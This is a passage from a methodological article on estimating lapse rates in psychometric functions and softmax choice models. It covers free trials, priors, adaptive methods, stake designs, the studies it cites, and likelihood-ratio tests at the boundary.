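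Wichmann and Hill's own figures show some bias in small data sets even when λ is free to vary, so the disagreement is mainly over whether more trials remove that bias regardless of where the stimuli are placed. Prins has the stronger argument, because placement affects how much the data reveal about λ. If an experiment includes few or no trials near the *asymptote*, the level at the top of the curve, the responses contain almost no information about λ. The fitting program can then offset changes in λ with changes in the threshold and slope, with little effect on the fit.

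The Palamedes Toolbox, software for fitting psychometric functions that Prins wrote with Kingdom, gives an example with 3,000 trials in *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*. The simulated observer never lapsed. It answered 600 times at each of five stimulus levels from −1 to 1, and even at the highest level its true chance of a correct answer was only 87%. The most probable combination of parameter values nevertheless had a lapse rate (λ) of 0.066, a threshold of −0.29 instead of 0, and a slope of 1.27 instead of 1.

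The data could do little to correct this. At each of the five levels, the true and fitted curves differ by less than 1 percentage point, while the sampling error with 600 trials is between 1.4 and 2 points. At a stimulus level of 4, which the observer never saw, the true curve gives 99.1% correct and the fitted one 93.2%. The best estimate of λ therefore came largely from random variation and from assumptions made before the experiment. The 3,000 trials narrowed the range of plausible values only slightly.

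An adaptive method that searches for the threshold produces this kind of data because it concentrates trials on the steep part of the curve. Prins points out that bias persists, and may even grow, when researchers collect data this way and then fit λ as a free parameter. A stakes experiment could have the same problem. If a program adjusted the payoffs to keep an agent's error rate near 25%, it would measure β efficiently but provide very little information about ε.

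### Trials at the asymptote

The most direct remedy is to include some trials so easy that an error is almost certainly a lapse. These are known as "free trials" in the Palamedes Toolbox. In the 3,000-trial example, 100 free trials would have been enough to show that the estimate was wrong. An observer with λ = 0.066 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all 100 right, while an observer who never lapses would almost certainly do so.

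Free trials are useful even to researchers who don't care about lapses, because knowing λ narrows the range of thresholds and slopes that fit the remaining data. A stakes experiment must include the equivalent trials at very high stakes, because no analysis can recover information about the floor that the choices don't contain.

The number of errors in such trials may vary more than the simple binomial model predicts, for example because an observer is alert in one block of trials and tired in the next. *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016) allows for this by letting the probability of a correct response vary randomly from block to block. In this model, the variance of the observed score is 1 + (N − 1)η² times the binomial variance, where N is the number of trials in a block and η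 measures how much the probability varies between blocks.

A value of η = 0.2, for example, represents moderate fluctuation. If all 100 free trials fall in a single block, it multiplies the variance by about 5, which raises the standard error of a 5% error rate from 2.2 percentage points to 4.9. Spreading the same trials over twenty blocks of five would raise it only to 2.3. An experimenter should therefore scatter the high-stakes choices through the session.

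### Prior distributions for λ

When there are too few free trials to determine λ, researchers can combine the responses with a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible each value of λ was before the experiment. Wichmann and Hill's rule is a simple prior in which all values between 0 and 0.06 are equally plausible and all others are impossible.

Treutwein and Strasburger argue that fitting a curve always involves some assumption about the lapse rate, λ. Fixing λ at one value amounts to a "needle-sharp" prior, which determines the estimate in advance. Leaving λ free treats every value as equally plausible, including impossible ones below 0 or above 1. They prefer a smooth beta prior, which keeps λ between 0 and 1, and recommend emphasising values from 0 to 5%.

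Kuss and colleagues put priors on all the parameters and report the range of values that remain plausible after the experiment. They found that this gave better confidence intervals than maximum likelihood combined with resampling of the data. But their method uses random sampling, and the researcher has to adjust and check the sampler's settings. Schütt and colleagues replaced the sampling with direct numerical integration in their software, psignifit 4, so that researchers can use the method without knowing how to tune a sampler.

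The default prior for λ in psignifit 4 is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10, which peaks at zero and has a mean of about 9%. Schütt and colleagues chose it because it gave relatively unbiased thresholds and widths (how gradually the curve rises) over a broad range of simulated lapse rates, and they tested the software with rates as high as 10%. When the data contain no evidence of lapsing, the prior slightly lowers the estimate of λ. They consider this acceptable because they mostly test highly trained observers, and they say that a prior that peaks above zero may suit other researchers better. Palamedes Toolbox likewise recommends different priors for animals, young children, experienced observers and undergraduates who take part for course credit.

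This default is equivalent to starting from a flat prior and then observing nine correct answers in trials that test only λ. With 5 errors in 100 free trials, the most probable λ is therefore 4.6%, close to the observed 5%. With 1 error in 10, it is 5.3%, about half the observed 10%. A prior can reasonably keep a small data set from producing absurd estimates, but a stakes experiment that reports ε should have enough high-stakes trials that the choice of prior makes little difference.

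### Sharing λ or fixing it

An observer often completes several conditions, such as different locations on a screen. If the observer is equally likely to lapse in all of them, researchers can fit the conditions together with a single λ, estimated from many more trials. In one of Prins's examples, with six conditions, the joint model has 8 parameters: six thresholds, one slope and one lapse rate. Fitting each condition separately, with its own threshold, slope and lapse rate, would take 18. Hierarchical models extend the idea to several observers. Each observer has a separate λ, but the other observers' data also help estimate it.

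Palamedes Toolbox describes a shared λ as a fair assumption in most cases, because lapses by definition don't depend on the stimulus. In a stakes experiment, the combined rule already shares λ across stakes, but this is a stronger assumption because some evidence suggests that lapses depend on reward.

Fixing λ at a small value is appropriate when an experiment is short, the threshold is the only quantity of interest, and earlier data show roughly how often such observers lapse. In further simulations, Wichmann and Hill found that fixing λ avoided significant bias only if the true lapse rate was within 0.01 of the chosen value. When one of them fits curves to data from detection and discrimination experiments, his estimates of λ range from 0 to 0.05 even for a single observer, so no fixed value would work for all of that observer's data.

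Prins reports that tests of whether an experimental factor changes the threshold are very robust to fixing λ at the wrong value. This doesn't help an experimenter who wants to measure ε, because fixing λ means assuming the answer.

### Adaptive methods that account for lapses

Adaptive methods can avoid the bias that Prins found if they take uncertainty about λ into account while choosing stimuli. Prins proposed such a method, *psi-marginal*, in 2013. It builds on the Psi method of Kontsevich and Tyler, in which a computer tracks how plausible each combination of parameter values is. Before each trial, the computer picks the stimulus whose response would, on average, most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

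If the computer gives uncertainty about λ the same weight as uncertainty about the threshold and slope, it uses many trials to estimate a quantity that most psychophysicists don't care about. If it assumes a fixed λ, its estimates of the threshold and slope may be biased. In psi-marginal, the computer keeps track of λ but adds up the probabilities over all its possible values before measuring the uncertainty, so only uncertainty about the threshold and slope counts. It tests the asymptote with a very easy stimulus only when learning about λ is the quickest way to reduce that uncertainty.

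Researchers can choose which parameters to treat as a nuisance. In another simulation, Prins treated both slope and lapse rate this way, and estimated the threshold more precisely but the slope less precisely. To measure lapses, an experimenter could instead treat β as the nuisance parameter, summing over it and counting only uncertainty about λ. The computer would then select mostly high stakes, with enough low ones to find where softmax errors become negligible.

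### Recognising people who respond at random

Clinical tests often have time for only about a hundred trials, and some patients guess on every one, which means ε = 1, or λ = 1/2 with two alternatives. In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) simulated depth-vision tests of 60, 90 and 120 trials to see how well six methods estimate thresholds and recognise people who only guess. One was the traditional method of constant stimuli, which uses stimulus strengths chosen in advance. The other five were adaptive, including Psi and a version of psi-marginal. A method missed a random responder if it returned a measurable threshold for someone who had only guessed.

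Under the assumption that performance never declines as the stimulus gets stronger, every method missed less than 1.1% of random responders. But in depth vision, performance can fall again when the difference in depth becomes too large. When Chopin and colleagues allowed for this, the method of constant stimuli missed between 56% and 63% of random responders, and Psi and its variant psi-grid missed between a fifth and a third. The three remaining methods, including psi-marginal, missed about 4% with 60 trials, 1% with 90 and 0.15% with 120.

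A curve that can rise and then fall can match chance patterns in random answers in more ways, which may explain the higher miss rates. Under the combined rule, an agent never errs more often at a higher stake, so the curve cannot fall and a purely random agent is easier to recognise. An experimenter who suspects that very high stakes make people perform worse, and so allows the error rate to rise again, would need more trials or a better way to choose the stakes.

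The study also did not try to measure lapse rates of a few per cent, which is far harder than recognising someone who always guesses. Chopin and colleagues fixed λ at 1.75% in every method, although their simulated observers had lapse rates from 0.5% to 3.5%. Their version of psi-marginal treated the slopes as a nuisance and did not estimate λ, so the study did not test Prins's remedy for lapses. For the method of constant stimuli, they cite Wichmann and Hill's finding that a fixed λ causes little bias if it is within one percentage point of the true value, and conclude that only a small fraction of the range was affected. But that condition holds only for lapse rates from 0.75% to 2.75%, which leaves out a third of the range they simulated.

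## Choosing stake levels and numbers of trials

Before running a stakes experiment, the experimenter has to decide what to multiply, how many stake levels to use, how far apart to set them, how many trials to run at each level, and what order to run them in.

### What to multiply

The experimenter should multiply every payoff by k and change nothing else. At k = 8, buttons worth 3 and 2 points become worth 24 and 16. The agent must actually receive the larger amounts. Showing 30 and 20 points while cutting the money earned per point to a tenth leaves the stakes unchanged. When a payoff is uncertain, such as a 50% chance of 6 points, the simplest approach is to multiply the prize and keep the probability the same.

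The payoffs should be visible on every trial, and the agent should learn nothing useful from choosing an option. Otherwise the agent may pick the worse option to find out more about it, and the analysis may count that choice as a lapse.

### How many stakes, and how far apart

The two-stake solution leaves no data for checking the combined rule. A third stake allows that check, and a fourth helps the series reach the error floor.

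A geometric series such as 1, 2, 4, 8 suits an experimenter who doesn't know β in advance. The error rate at stake k depends on the product βk, so an agent with twice the β has the same error rates at stakes 1, 2 and 4 as the original has at 2, 4 and 8. The series therefore covers a much wider range of possible agents than stakes of 1, 2, 3 and 4. At k = 4, softmax noise still causes about a quarter of the mixed agent's errors (ε = 0.10, β = 1).

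A pilot estimate of β sets the top stake. For the softmax error rate to fall to 0.1%, βkΔV has to reach 6.9, the logarithm of 999, so the top stake should be at least 6.9/(βΔV). Suppose an agent makes 29 errors in 100 pilot trials with ΔV = 1. The log odds of a correct choice give β = 0.90, so the top stake should be at least 7.7, or 8 after rounding up. But the standard error of β is 0.22. If the true β were two standard errors lower, the top stake would have to be 15, so a cautious experimenter would add k = 16. This fifth stake also helps if β is 0.90, because similar error rates at 8 and 16 are evidence that the curve has levelled off.

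Lapses in the pilot make this calculation more cautious, because they add errors, which lower the estimate of β and so raise the recommended top stake. Diminishing sensitivity to money is a bigger problem, because it can make the recommended stake too low. If each doubling of the payoffs multiplies the value difference by only 1.7, the mixed agent's softmax error rate at k = 8 is 0.7% instead of 0.03%.

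### How many trials at each stake

Low stakes alone give a very poor estimate of ε. With 200 trials each at k = 1 and k = 2, the mixed agent's error rates are 29.2 ± 3.2% and 15.7 ± 2.6% (± standard error), and the ratio R in the two-stake solution is 1.65 ± 0.28. A pure softmax agent with the same error rate at k = 1 has R = 1.70, so the two agents differ by a fifth of the standard error. If the error rate at k = 1 stays at 29.2%, the solution gives ε = 0.39 when R is one standard error below its expected value, at 1.37, and a negative ε when R is one standard error above.

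Moving trials to higher stakes improves the estimate greatly. The next table gives approximate standard errors for three ways of dividing 400 trials, assuming that the combined rule is right:

| Trials at k = 1, 2, 4, 8 | Standard error of ε | Standard error of β |
|---|---|---|
| 200, 200, 0, 0 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.038 | 0.17 |
| 50, 100, 50, 200 | 0.030 | 0.18 |

The last design is a good default for measuring lapses. It puts half the trials at the top stake, which is the most informative about ε, and a quarter at k = 2, which is the most informative of the four stakes about this agent's β.

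The trials at k = 8 can also be used to estimate ε in a way that barely depends on the softmax form. With 200 of them, the floor is 5.0 ± 1.5%, so ε is about 10 ± 3%. Reaching the same precision from stakes 1 and 2 would require more than 20,000 trials at each.

If the agent makes no errors in n independent trials at the top stake, the data still set an upper limit on the floor. An agent with error rate p would do this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. The 95% upper bound on the floor is therefore about 3/n, and the bound on ε is about 6/n.

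| Trials at the top stake | Standard error of ε, if ε is 10% | Upper bound on ε after no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.6 points | 10% |
| 200 | 3.1 points | 3% |
| 600 | 1.8 points | 1% |

A single error in 200 trials raises the bound on ε from 3% to about 4.7%, and a second raises it to 6.3%.

These figures apply to one agent with a constant lapse probability. Ten people with 20 top-stake trials each also give 200 trials, but those trials estimate the group's average lapse probability and provide little information about any one person. Discarding participants for careless answers, a common way to clean data, is also risky because it removes the people who lapse most.

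### Mixing the stakes or running them in blocks

The experimenter should normally mix the stakes in random order. If all the high-stakes trials come last, participants will be tired and lapse more often in those trials, and the experimenter can't separate the effect of fatigue from that of the stake.

Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues (2022) faced a version of this problem in *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff*. Their participants picked apples in four seven-minute blocks, which alternated between short and long travel times from tree to tree. Neighbouring blocks differed both in travel time and in how long the participants had been working, so the researchers had to compare the first half of the session with the second to look for changes over time.

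Mixing stake levels works only if participants notice the stake on each trial. Experimenters should display or say the stake before the options appear, and use practice trials to check that participants understand it.

### Adding a constant to both payoffs

Multiplying the payoffs increases both the difference between them and the amount the agent earns whichever option it picks. The larger sums alone might make a person more alert. To test for this, the experimenter can run control trials that add a constant to both payoffs. Adding 17.5 to 3 and 2 gives 20.5 and 19.5, which differ by 1 point and have the same average as 24 and 16. Softmax choice depends only on the difference, so the mixed agent should err in 29.2% of the control trials, as it does at baseline, but in only 5.0% of choices between 24 and 16. If errors fall below baseline in the control trials, the larger sums have probably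 affected motivation or attention.

Guaranteed money can have such an effect. Manohar, Finzi and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct Motivational Effects of Contingent and Noncontingent Rewards*, asked 30 people to move their eyes to a target as fast as possible. Before some trials, a spoken cue told them they would receive 10 pence regardless of speed, and before others that they would receive nothing. With the guaranteed 10 pence, peak eye speed was slightly higher (428 degrees per second against 422), and the size of the movements varied less (a standard deviation of 1.07 degrees against 1.29). If a guaranteed reward also makes hand movements less variable, it could reduce slips in a choice task. Two further experiments replicated the effect on speed, but a guaranteed loss of 10 pence did not make people faster.

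The control can miss another kind of motivation. People in the same study also moved faster when the reward depended on their speed than when they had the same chance of a random reward. The two effects were uncorrelated across people. *Dopamine promotes instrumental motivation, but reduces reward-related vigour* (Grogan, Sandhu and colleagues, 2020) also found that dopamine affected the two kinds of motivation differently in patients with Parkinson's disease. In *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information*, people who expected a reward regardless of performance behaved much as they did without one.

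Adding a constant to every payoff in the control trials increases only the guaranteed part of the reward. Even if errors don't fall in these trials, participants may still concentrate harder when more depends on their choice. No choice of payoffs can fully rule this out, because the gain from concentrating is a share of the payoff difference, so it grows with that difference.

The control also needs a version with a large payoff difference. If larger sums halve the mixed agent's lapse probability, its error rate at baseline falls only from 29.2% to 28.0%, a drop too small to detect in 200 trials. With options worth 24 and 16, the error rate falls from 5.0% to 2.5%. The experimenter should therefore add a constant to the top-stake payoffs too, for example offering 124 and 116, and plan for several hundred trials of each kind.

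If errors rise when the constant is added, the agent may be comparing ratios instead of differences. For such an agent, 24 against 16 is exactly as hard as 3 against 2, so multiplying the payoffs leaves its error rate unchanged, as it would for an epsilon-greedy agent. Adding a constant distinguishes the two. For example, if value is proportional to the logarithm of the payoff and the baseline error rate is 29%, the ratio-comparing agent errs in 47% of choices between 20.5 and 19.5, while an epsilon-greedy agent still errs in 29%.

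### Offering an option that is plainly worse

Another way to find lapses is to add a third option that no attentive agent would want. Softmax errors go mostly to the second-best option, while lapses spread evenly over all three. Suppose the options are worth 10, 9 and 2 points:

| Agent | Takes 10 | Takes 9 | Takes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (ε = 0.10, β = 1) | 69.1% | 27.5% | 3.4% |
| Pure softmax (β = 0.81) | 69.1% | 30.8% | 0.1% |

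The agents choose the best option equally often, but the mixed agent takes the worst one about 30 times as often as the pure softmax agent. Nearly all of the mixed agent's worst-option choices are lapses. Since a lapsing agent picks each of the three options equally often, ε is about three times the share of choices that go to the worst one. With 200 trials, the standard error of ε is 3.8 percentage points, slightly larger than in a two-option experiment with 200 top-stake trials. If the agent never takes the worst option in n trials, the upper bound on ε is about 9/n.

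*Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* (Dubois, Habicht and colleagues, 2021) shows the same contrast in simulations and uses it in a drug experiment. On each trial, participants chose among three apple trees, drawn from four kinds, and larger apples earned more money. Two kinds had good apples on average, and participants saw three samples from one and one sample from the other. A "novel" tree was about as good but came with no samples. A "low-value" tree had a lower average, and its one sample was always the smallest apple on the screen.

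Participants picked one apple in half of the 400 trials and six in the other half, where what they learned from the first pick could improve later ones. Dubois and colleagues analysed only the first pick. Picking from an unfamiliar tree can be a sensible way to learn, but they expected people to pick from the low-value tree only when ignoring what they knew. They call choosing this way "value-free random exploration" and model it with the ε from epsilon-greedy choice.

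Sixty healthy volunteers took part, 20 in each of three groups. One group received 40 mg of propranolol, which blocks certain noradrenaline receptors. Another received 400 mg of amisulpride, which blocks certain dopamine receptors. The third received a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had received which. The researchers excluded one person from the amisulpride group who had chosen at chance level.

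| | Placebo | Amisulpride | Propranolol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value choices, one apple | 4.28% | 3.32% | 2.50% |
| Low-value choices, six apples | 5.35% | 5.45% | 3.45% |
| Fitted ε, one apple | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Fitted ε, six apples | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

People on propranolol took the low-value tree less often than people in the other groups, and their fitted ε was lower. The drug effect on low-value choices had a p-value of 0.002 after adjustment for group differences in IQ and mood, but 0.089 without it. The unadjusted p-value for the effect on ε was 0.048. In cross-validation, which tests a model on choices left out of the fit, the model that predicted best included ε for 49 of the 59 people.

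As further evidence, Dubois and colleagues report that people on propranolol more often repeated their choice when an identical trial came up again. This is weaker evidence for fewer lapses, because less softmax noise would also make choices more consistent. In the three-option example, the mixed and pure softmax agents would repeat their choices at almost the same rate, 55% and 57%.

The drug finding also needs replication. Cremer and colleagues gave the same doses to 69 people in an apple-picking task and found that participants used value information less under propranolol. This suggests that they chose more randomly under the drug, although deciding when to leave a tree differs from comparing three trees.

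### Whether low-value choices were lapses

Participants took the low-value tree more often when they had six apples to pick and exploring was more useful. Dubois and colleagues argue that lapses of attention should not depend on the condition and should produce faster or more variable responses, but response times for the low-value tree did not differ from those for the other trees. They conclude that people were exploring deliberately, with little mental effort.

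The argument from response times is reasonable, but the argument from trial length is less convincing. A poor first pick is the whole trial when there is only one apple to pick, but only one of six picks in the longer trials, so people may have paid less attention when a mistake mattered less. Under either explanation, ε was not a fixed property of the person.

Some of these choices were probably not random lapses. The reported percentages are out of all 200 trials of each length, but only 150 of those trials offered the low-value tree. In the one-apple trials, the placebo group therefore chose the tree 5.7% of the time when it was offered. Uniform random choice with ε = 0.12 accounts for only 4.0%. The rest presumably came from noise in people's judgements of value, which suggests that the tree was not bad enough to isolate lapses.

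### A larger study of impulsivity

Dubois and Hauser (2022), in *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, ran the task online with 580 people. A journal had accepted their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collected the data. People took the low-value tree in 3.9% of one-apple trials and 5.0% of six-apple trials, and the average ε rose from 0.099 to 0.134. This is much stronger evidence for the effect of the condition than the drug study could provide.

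People with higher scores on an impulsivity questionnaire tended to have a higher ε, with a correlation of 0.17, or 0.12 after adjustment for age and IQ. The unadjusted correlation is weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ε between people. It was somewhat stronger for the questions about acting without thinking (0.20). Impulsivity scores did not correlate with the model's bonus for novel trees.

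The estimates of ε did not depend much on how the model described the rest of the choice process. The two best models fitted almost equally well, and their estimates of ε correlated at 0.85 or higher across people.

A study of individual differences needs enough participants as well as enough trials. An earlier study of young people, *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, found a correlation of 0.26 between ε and symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Dubois and Hauser calculated that 190 people would give them a 95% chance of detecting a correlation that large, but they recruited 580 so that they could detect one as small as 0.15. They found a correlation of 0.17, which they would have had only about a 65% chance of detecting with 190 people.

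They also replaced 77 people who gave incomplete data, scored at chance level, averaged under 1.5 seconds for their first pick, or failed an attention check. These rules are sensible for a study of exploration, but they probably removed some of the people who lapsed most, so the average ε may be too low for the population sampled.

### A third option compared with higher stakes

Adding a plainly worse third option can reveal lapses at a single stake, which helps when the experimenter can't afford large payoffs or can't change them. It also lets the experimenter distinguish errors by which wrong option the agent chose, which isn't possible with only two options.

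However, the estimate of ε depends more heavily on how lapses are distributed. If a lapsing person always presses the middle button, the worst option gets all the lapses when it is in the middle and none otherwise. Shuffling the positions corrects the average, but it doesn't help if people lapse by repeating a familiar choice, because they then avoid the worst option even when they are not attending to the payoffs. Curiosity can also lead people to choose an option that the experimenter considers plainly worse.

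A single stake also can't show whether the worst option is bad enough to be chosen almost only through lapses. Suppose the three options are worth 10, 9 and 7 points. The mixed agent chooses the worst one in 6.5% of trials, and tripling that share gives an estimate of ε = 0.19, almost twice the true value. If the experimenter doubles all the payoffs, the share falls to 3.5% and the estimate to 0.11. A three-option experiment should therefore also include at least two stakes.

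## Fitting the combined model and testing for a lapse

Suppose an agent makes 200 choices at each of four stakes, with ΔV = 1, and errs 58 times at k = 1, 31 at k = 2, 13 at k = 4 and 10 at k = 8. The mixed agent (ε = 0.10, β = 1) would make 58.4, 31.5, 13.2 and 10.1 errors on average, so a sound fitting procedure should return values close to those parameters. Real data would scatter more widely around these averages.

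### The likelihood

The *likelihood* of a pair of values for ε and β is the probability that an agent with those values would make the observed choices. If the choices are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the logarithm of the likelihood is a sum. With n choices and m errors at each stake,

log L(ε, β) = sum over stakes of [m·ln P + (n − m)·ln(1 − P)]

where P is the error probability that the combined rule gives for that stake.

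For ε = 0.10 and β = 1, P is 0.0503 at the top stake, so that stake contributes 10 × ln 0.0503 + 190 × ln 0.9497 = −39.7. The four stakes together give −294.5. When the payoff difference varies from trial to trial, the same formula applies with one term for each choice.

### Finding the best-fitting values

A fitting program adjusts ε and β until the log-likelihood stops rising, while keeping ε between 0 and 1 and β above 0. One way to enforce these limits is to write ε = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) and β = exp(b) and let the program search over a and b, which can take any value. With this method, ε can approach 0 but never reach it. If the data contain no sign of lapses, a drifts towards minus infinity, and the analyst should treat the estimate of ε as zero.

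Another way is to set hard limits on the parameters, but this can distort comparisons between people. Nunes and Rudiuk (2018), in *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, simulated people learning which of several slot machines paid best, then fitted a learning rate and an inverse temperature, β, to their choices. They confined β to values between about 1.28 and 11.6 in one condition and used smooth prior distributions in the other. The hard limits substantially truncated the estimates. When two people's estimates land on the same limit, we can no longer tell who had the higher value, and Nunes and Rudiuk advise against such limits. Their simulation did favor the smooth priors, because the true inverse temperatures came from the central 98% of the same distribution later used as the prior.

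A lapse probability can't be negative, so a test for lapses has to test a value, ε = 0, at the edge of the allowed range. A smooth prior whose density falls to zero at ε = 0 is a poor choice for this test, because it makes the estimate positive even for an agent that never lapses. Maximum likelihood is better for the test, though a smooth prior is more useful for ranking people by how often they lapse.

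The program should also start from several points. At β = 20, softmax errors are so rare at every stake that a small change in β has no measurable effect on the log-likelihood. A program that starts there may adjust only ε and stop far from the best fit, at ε = 0.28 with a log-likelihood of −324.0. Nine starting points, combining ε = 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3 with βΔV = 0.3, 1 and 3, are usually enough for a model with two parameters. The analyst keeps the solution with the highest log-likelihood and checks that several starting points lead to it.

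### Comparing the fits with and without lapses

The analyst fits the combined model, then fits it again with ε fixed at 0. Fitting the epsilon-greedy rule as well shows whether the data require softmax noise:

| Model | ε | β | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.28 | infinite | −324.0 | 649.9 |
| Pure softmax | 0 | 0.58 | −310.3 | 622.6 |
| Combined | 0.099 | 1.01 | −294.5 | 593.0 |

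The last column is the *Akaike information criterion*, which equals twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. Lower is better, so the combined model is clearly preferred despite its extra parameter. Its standard errors are 0.026 for ε and 0.12 for β. The 95% confidence interval for ε runs from about 5% to 16%, so 800 choices are enough to show that this agent lapses, but only enough to estimate how often to within a factor of three.

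The *likelihood-ratio statistic* is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods of two models, one of which is a special case of the other. For the combined and pure softmax models it is 2 × (310.29 − 294.49) = 31.6. Because each log-likelihood is a sum over stakes, the statistic can be split by stake too:

| Stake | Errors made | Pure softmax fit | Combined fit | Contribution to the statistic |
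|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 58 | 71.6 | 58.0 | 4.2 |
| k = 2 | 31 | 47.5 | 31.0 | 8.2 |
| k = 4 | 13 | 17.7 | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| k = 8 | 10 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 17.7 |

More than half of the statistic comes from the top stake, where the agent made 10 errors and the pure softmax fit predicts 1.9. Most of the rest comes indirectly from the same errors, which lower the fitted β to 0.58. This makes the fit predict too many errors at the two lowest stakes.

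Without the 200 choices at k = 8, pure softmax fits the other three stakes fairly well with β = 0.76, and the likelihood-ratio statistic drops from 31.6 to 3.1. The combined model still estimates ε at about 0.10, but the standard error of that estimate nearly doubles to 0.05. The evidence for lapses in this data set therefore depends mainly on ten responses, and an experimenter should look at them individually. If all ten came in one short stretch of the session, the participant may have stopped paying attention for a few minutes instead of lapsing at random throughout.

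### Why the 5% cutoff is 2.71

The usual 5% cutoff for a likelihood-ratio statistic with one extra parameter is 3.84, because the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples if the smaller model is true. This result assumes that the extra parameter's true value lies inside its permitted range, but under pure softmax choice the true value of ε is 0, which is at the edge of that range.

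If ε could be negative, sampling error would push its best estimate below zero in about half of all experiments on an agent that never lapses. Because ε is constrained to be at least 0, the program returns ε = 0 in those experiments, the two models coincide and the statistic is 0. The statistic follows the chi-squared distribution only in the other half. To limit false positives to 5% overall, the analyst should set the threshold at 2.71, the value that a chi-squared variable exceeds 10% of the time.

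An analyst who uses 3.84 as the cutoff gets a false positive rate of 2.5% and misses some real lapses. In the example without the top stake, the statistic of 3.1 has a p-value of 0.038 with the correct distribution and 0.076 with the usual one. An analyst who uses the Akaike criterion chooses the combined model whenever the statistic exceeds 2, which would happen in about 8% of experiments with an agent that never lapses.

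Moffatt and Peters check for trembles with what econometricians call the classical trinity of tests. The likelihood-ratio test is one of the three. The *Wald test* needs only the combined fit, and divides the estimate of ε by its standard error. The *score test* (or Lagrange multiplier test) needs only the lapse-free fit, and measures how steeply the log-likelihood would rise if ε moved up from zero. In large samples the three should nearly agree when lapses are absent or very rare. For the worked data set, they give quite different values on the same chi-squared scale:

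| Test | Models fitted | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | combined | 14.2 |
| Likelihood ratio | both | 31.6 |
| Score | pure softmax | 47.7 |

All three statistics are far above 2.71, so they lead to the same conclusion. But their disagreement is a sign that large-sample formulas are unreliable here, partly because the lapse-free fit predicts only 1.9 errors at the top stake. The score statistic is the largest because each error at that stake counts as evidence against a very small predicted error rate. The Wald statistic is the smallest because its standard error comes from the combined fit, where errors at k = 8 are common and their number varies more.

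With fewer trials, a single response can change the test's result. For the agent described earlier that made 27, 12, 2 and 0 errors in 100 trials at each stake, the fitted ε and the likelihood-ratio statistic are both 0. One more error at the top stake raises the statistic to about 4.0, above both cutoffs.

In such cases the analyst can replace the formula with a simulation called a *parametric bootstrap*. The analyst generates several thousand data sets from the fitted pure softmax model, with the same number of trials at each stake as in the real experiment, then fits both models to each data set and records the likelihood-ratio statistic. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics that are at least as large as the real one. This handles both the boundary and the small error counts, but it still assumes the softmax form is correct.

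### Testing for trembles in a group of people

Moffatt and Peters also extend their method to *panel data*, in which each person makes many choices, and apply it to data from a well-known economic experiment. Pooling people without allowing for their differences can make it look as if they lapse. If one person has β = 2 and another has β = 0.3, and neither ever lapses, they err in 4.2% of their combined choices at k = 8. The second person makes almost all of those errors, but an analyst who fits one β to both people may attribute them to lapses.

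Fitting each person separately avoids this problem but requires many choices per person. In the experiments that Loomes and colleagues analysed, each person made 90 choices. Someone who trembles 3% of the time would do so in about three of those choices and make one or two errors as a result, which is too few to estimate their tremble rate. Loomes and colleagues therefore used a random-effects model, in which people's characteristics follow a distribution estimated from everyone's choices.

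They paired their models of error with two theories of how people value risky prospects. In expected utility theory, people weight each outcome by its probability. In rank-dependent theory, people may distort the probabilities, for instance by giving too much weight to a small chance of the best prize. The best-fitting model combined rank-dependent theory with random preferences and a tremble.

In *Experimetrics*, Moffatt (2020) explains why economists also add a tremble to the Fechner model. One lottery *dominates* another if its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower and, for some amounts, is higher. If Fechner noise is small, choosing the dominated lottery may require an extremely large error. A few such choices can distort the other estimates, much as a lapse at a high stake distorts β. Moffatt's formula for the probability of a choice is the combined rule with normal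 instead of logistic noise.

A tremble is even more necessary in a random-preference model. A person who prefers more money to less will rank the dominating lottery higher whatever their attitude to risk that day, so without trembles the model gives a dominated choice a probability of zero. One such choice in the data then makes the likelihood zero. Adding a tremble can therefore greatly improve the fit, even if trembles are rare.

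In Loomes and Sugden's 1998 paper, which Moffatt cites, people chose the dominated lottery in about 1.5% of dominance problems. This gives a rough estimate of how rare trembles are. If all those choices were trembles, and a trembling person picks either lottery with equal probability, the tremble rate was about 3%. Apart from sampling error, this is an upper limit for those problems, because ordinary noise could also have caused some of the violations when the lotteries were close in value.

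### Trembles that become rarer with practice

Loomes and colleagues found that people trembled less often as they gained experience, and that their choices moved closer to expected utility theory. Moffatt suggests that some early trembles may come from not understanding the task, and models the decline as

ε(t) = ε₀·exp(ε₁t)

Here t is the choice's position in the session, ε₀ is the tremble probability at the start, and ε₁ is negative if trembles become rarer. For example, if ε₀ = 0.06 and ε₁ = −0.02, a person trembles in 6% of choices at the start and 1% by the ninetieth choice. Fitting a model with a constant ε would give an estimate near 2.8%, the average over the session.

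This can mislead an experimenter who raises the stakes during the session. In the same example, the average tremble probability is 4.0% in the first 45 choices and 1.6% in the last 45. If all the high-stakes choices came in the second half, the estimated floor would be too low for the whole session, and trembles would seem to depend on the stake. Random ordering protects against this, as it does against fatigue. Moffatt recommends giving each person the tasks in a different order.

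The analyst can test for a decline in trembles by fitting the model with and without ε₁. The usual cutoff of 3.84 is appropriate if trembles do occur, because ε₁ can be positive or negative, so its null value of zero is not at the edge of its range. If ε₀ is zero, there are no trembles to decline and the data contain no information about ε₁, so the analyst should test for trembles first.

### Checking that the fit can recover known values

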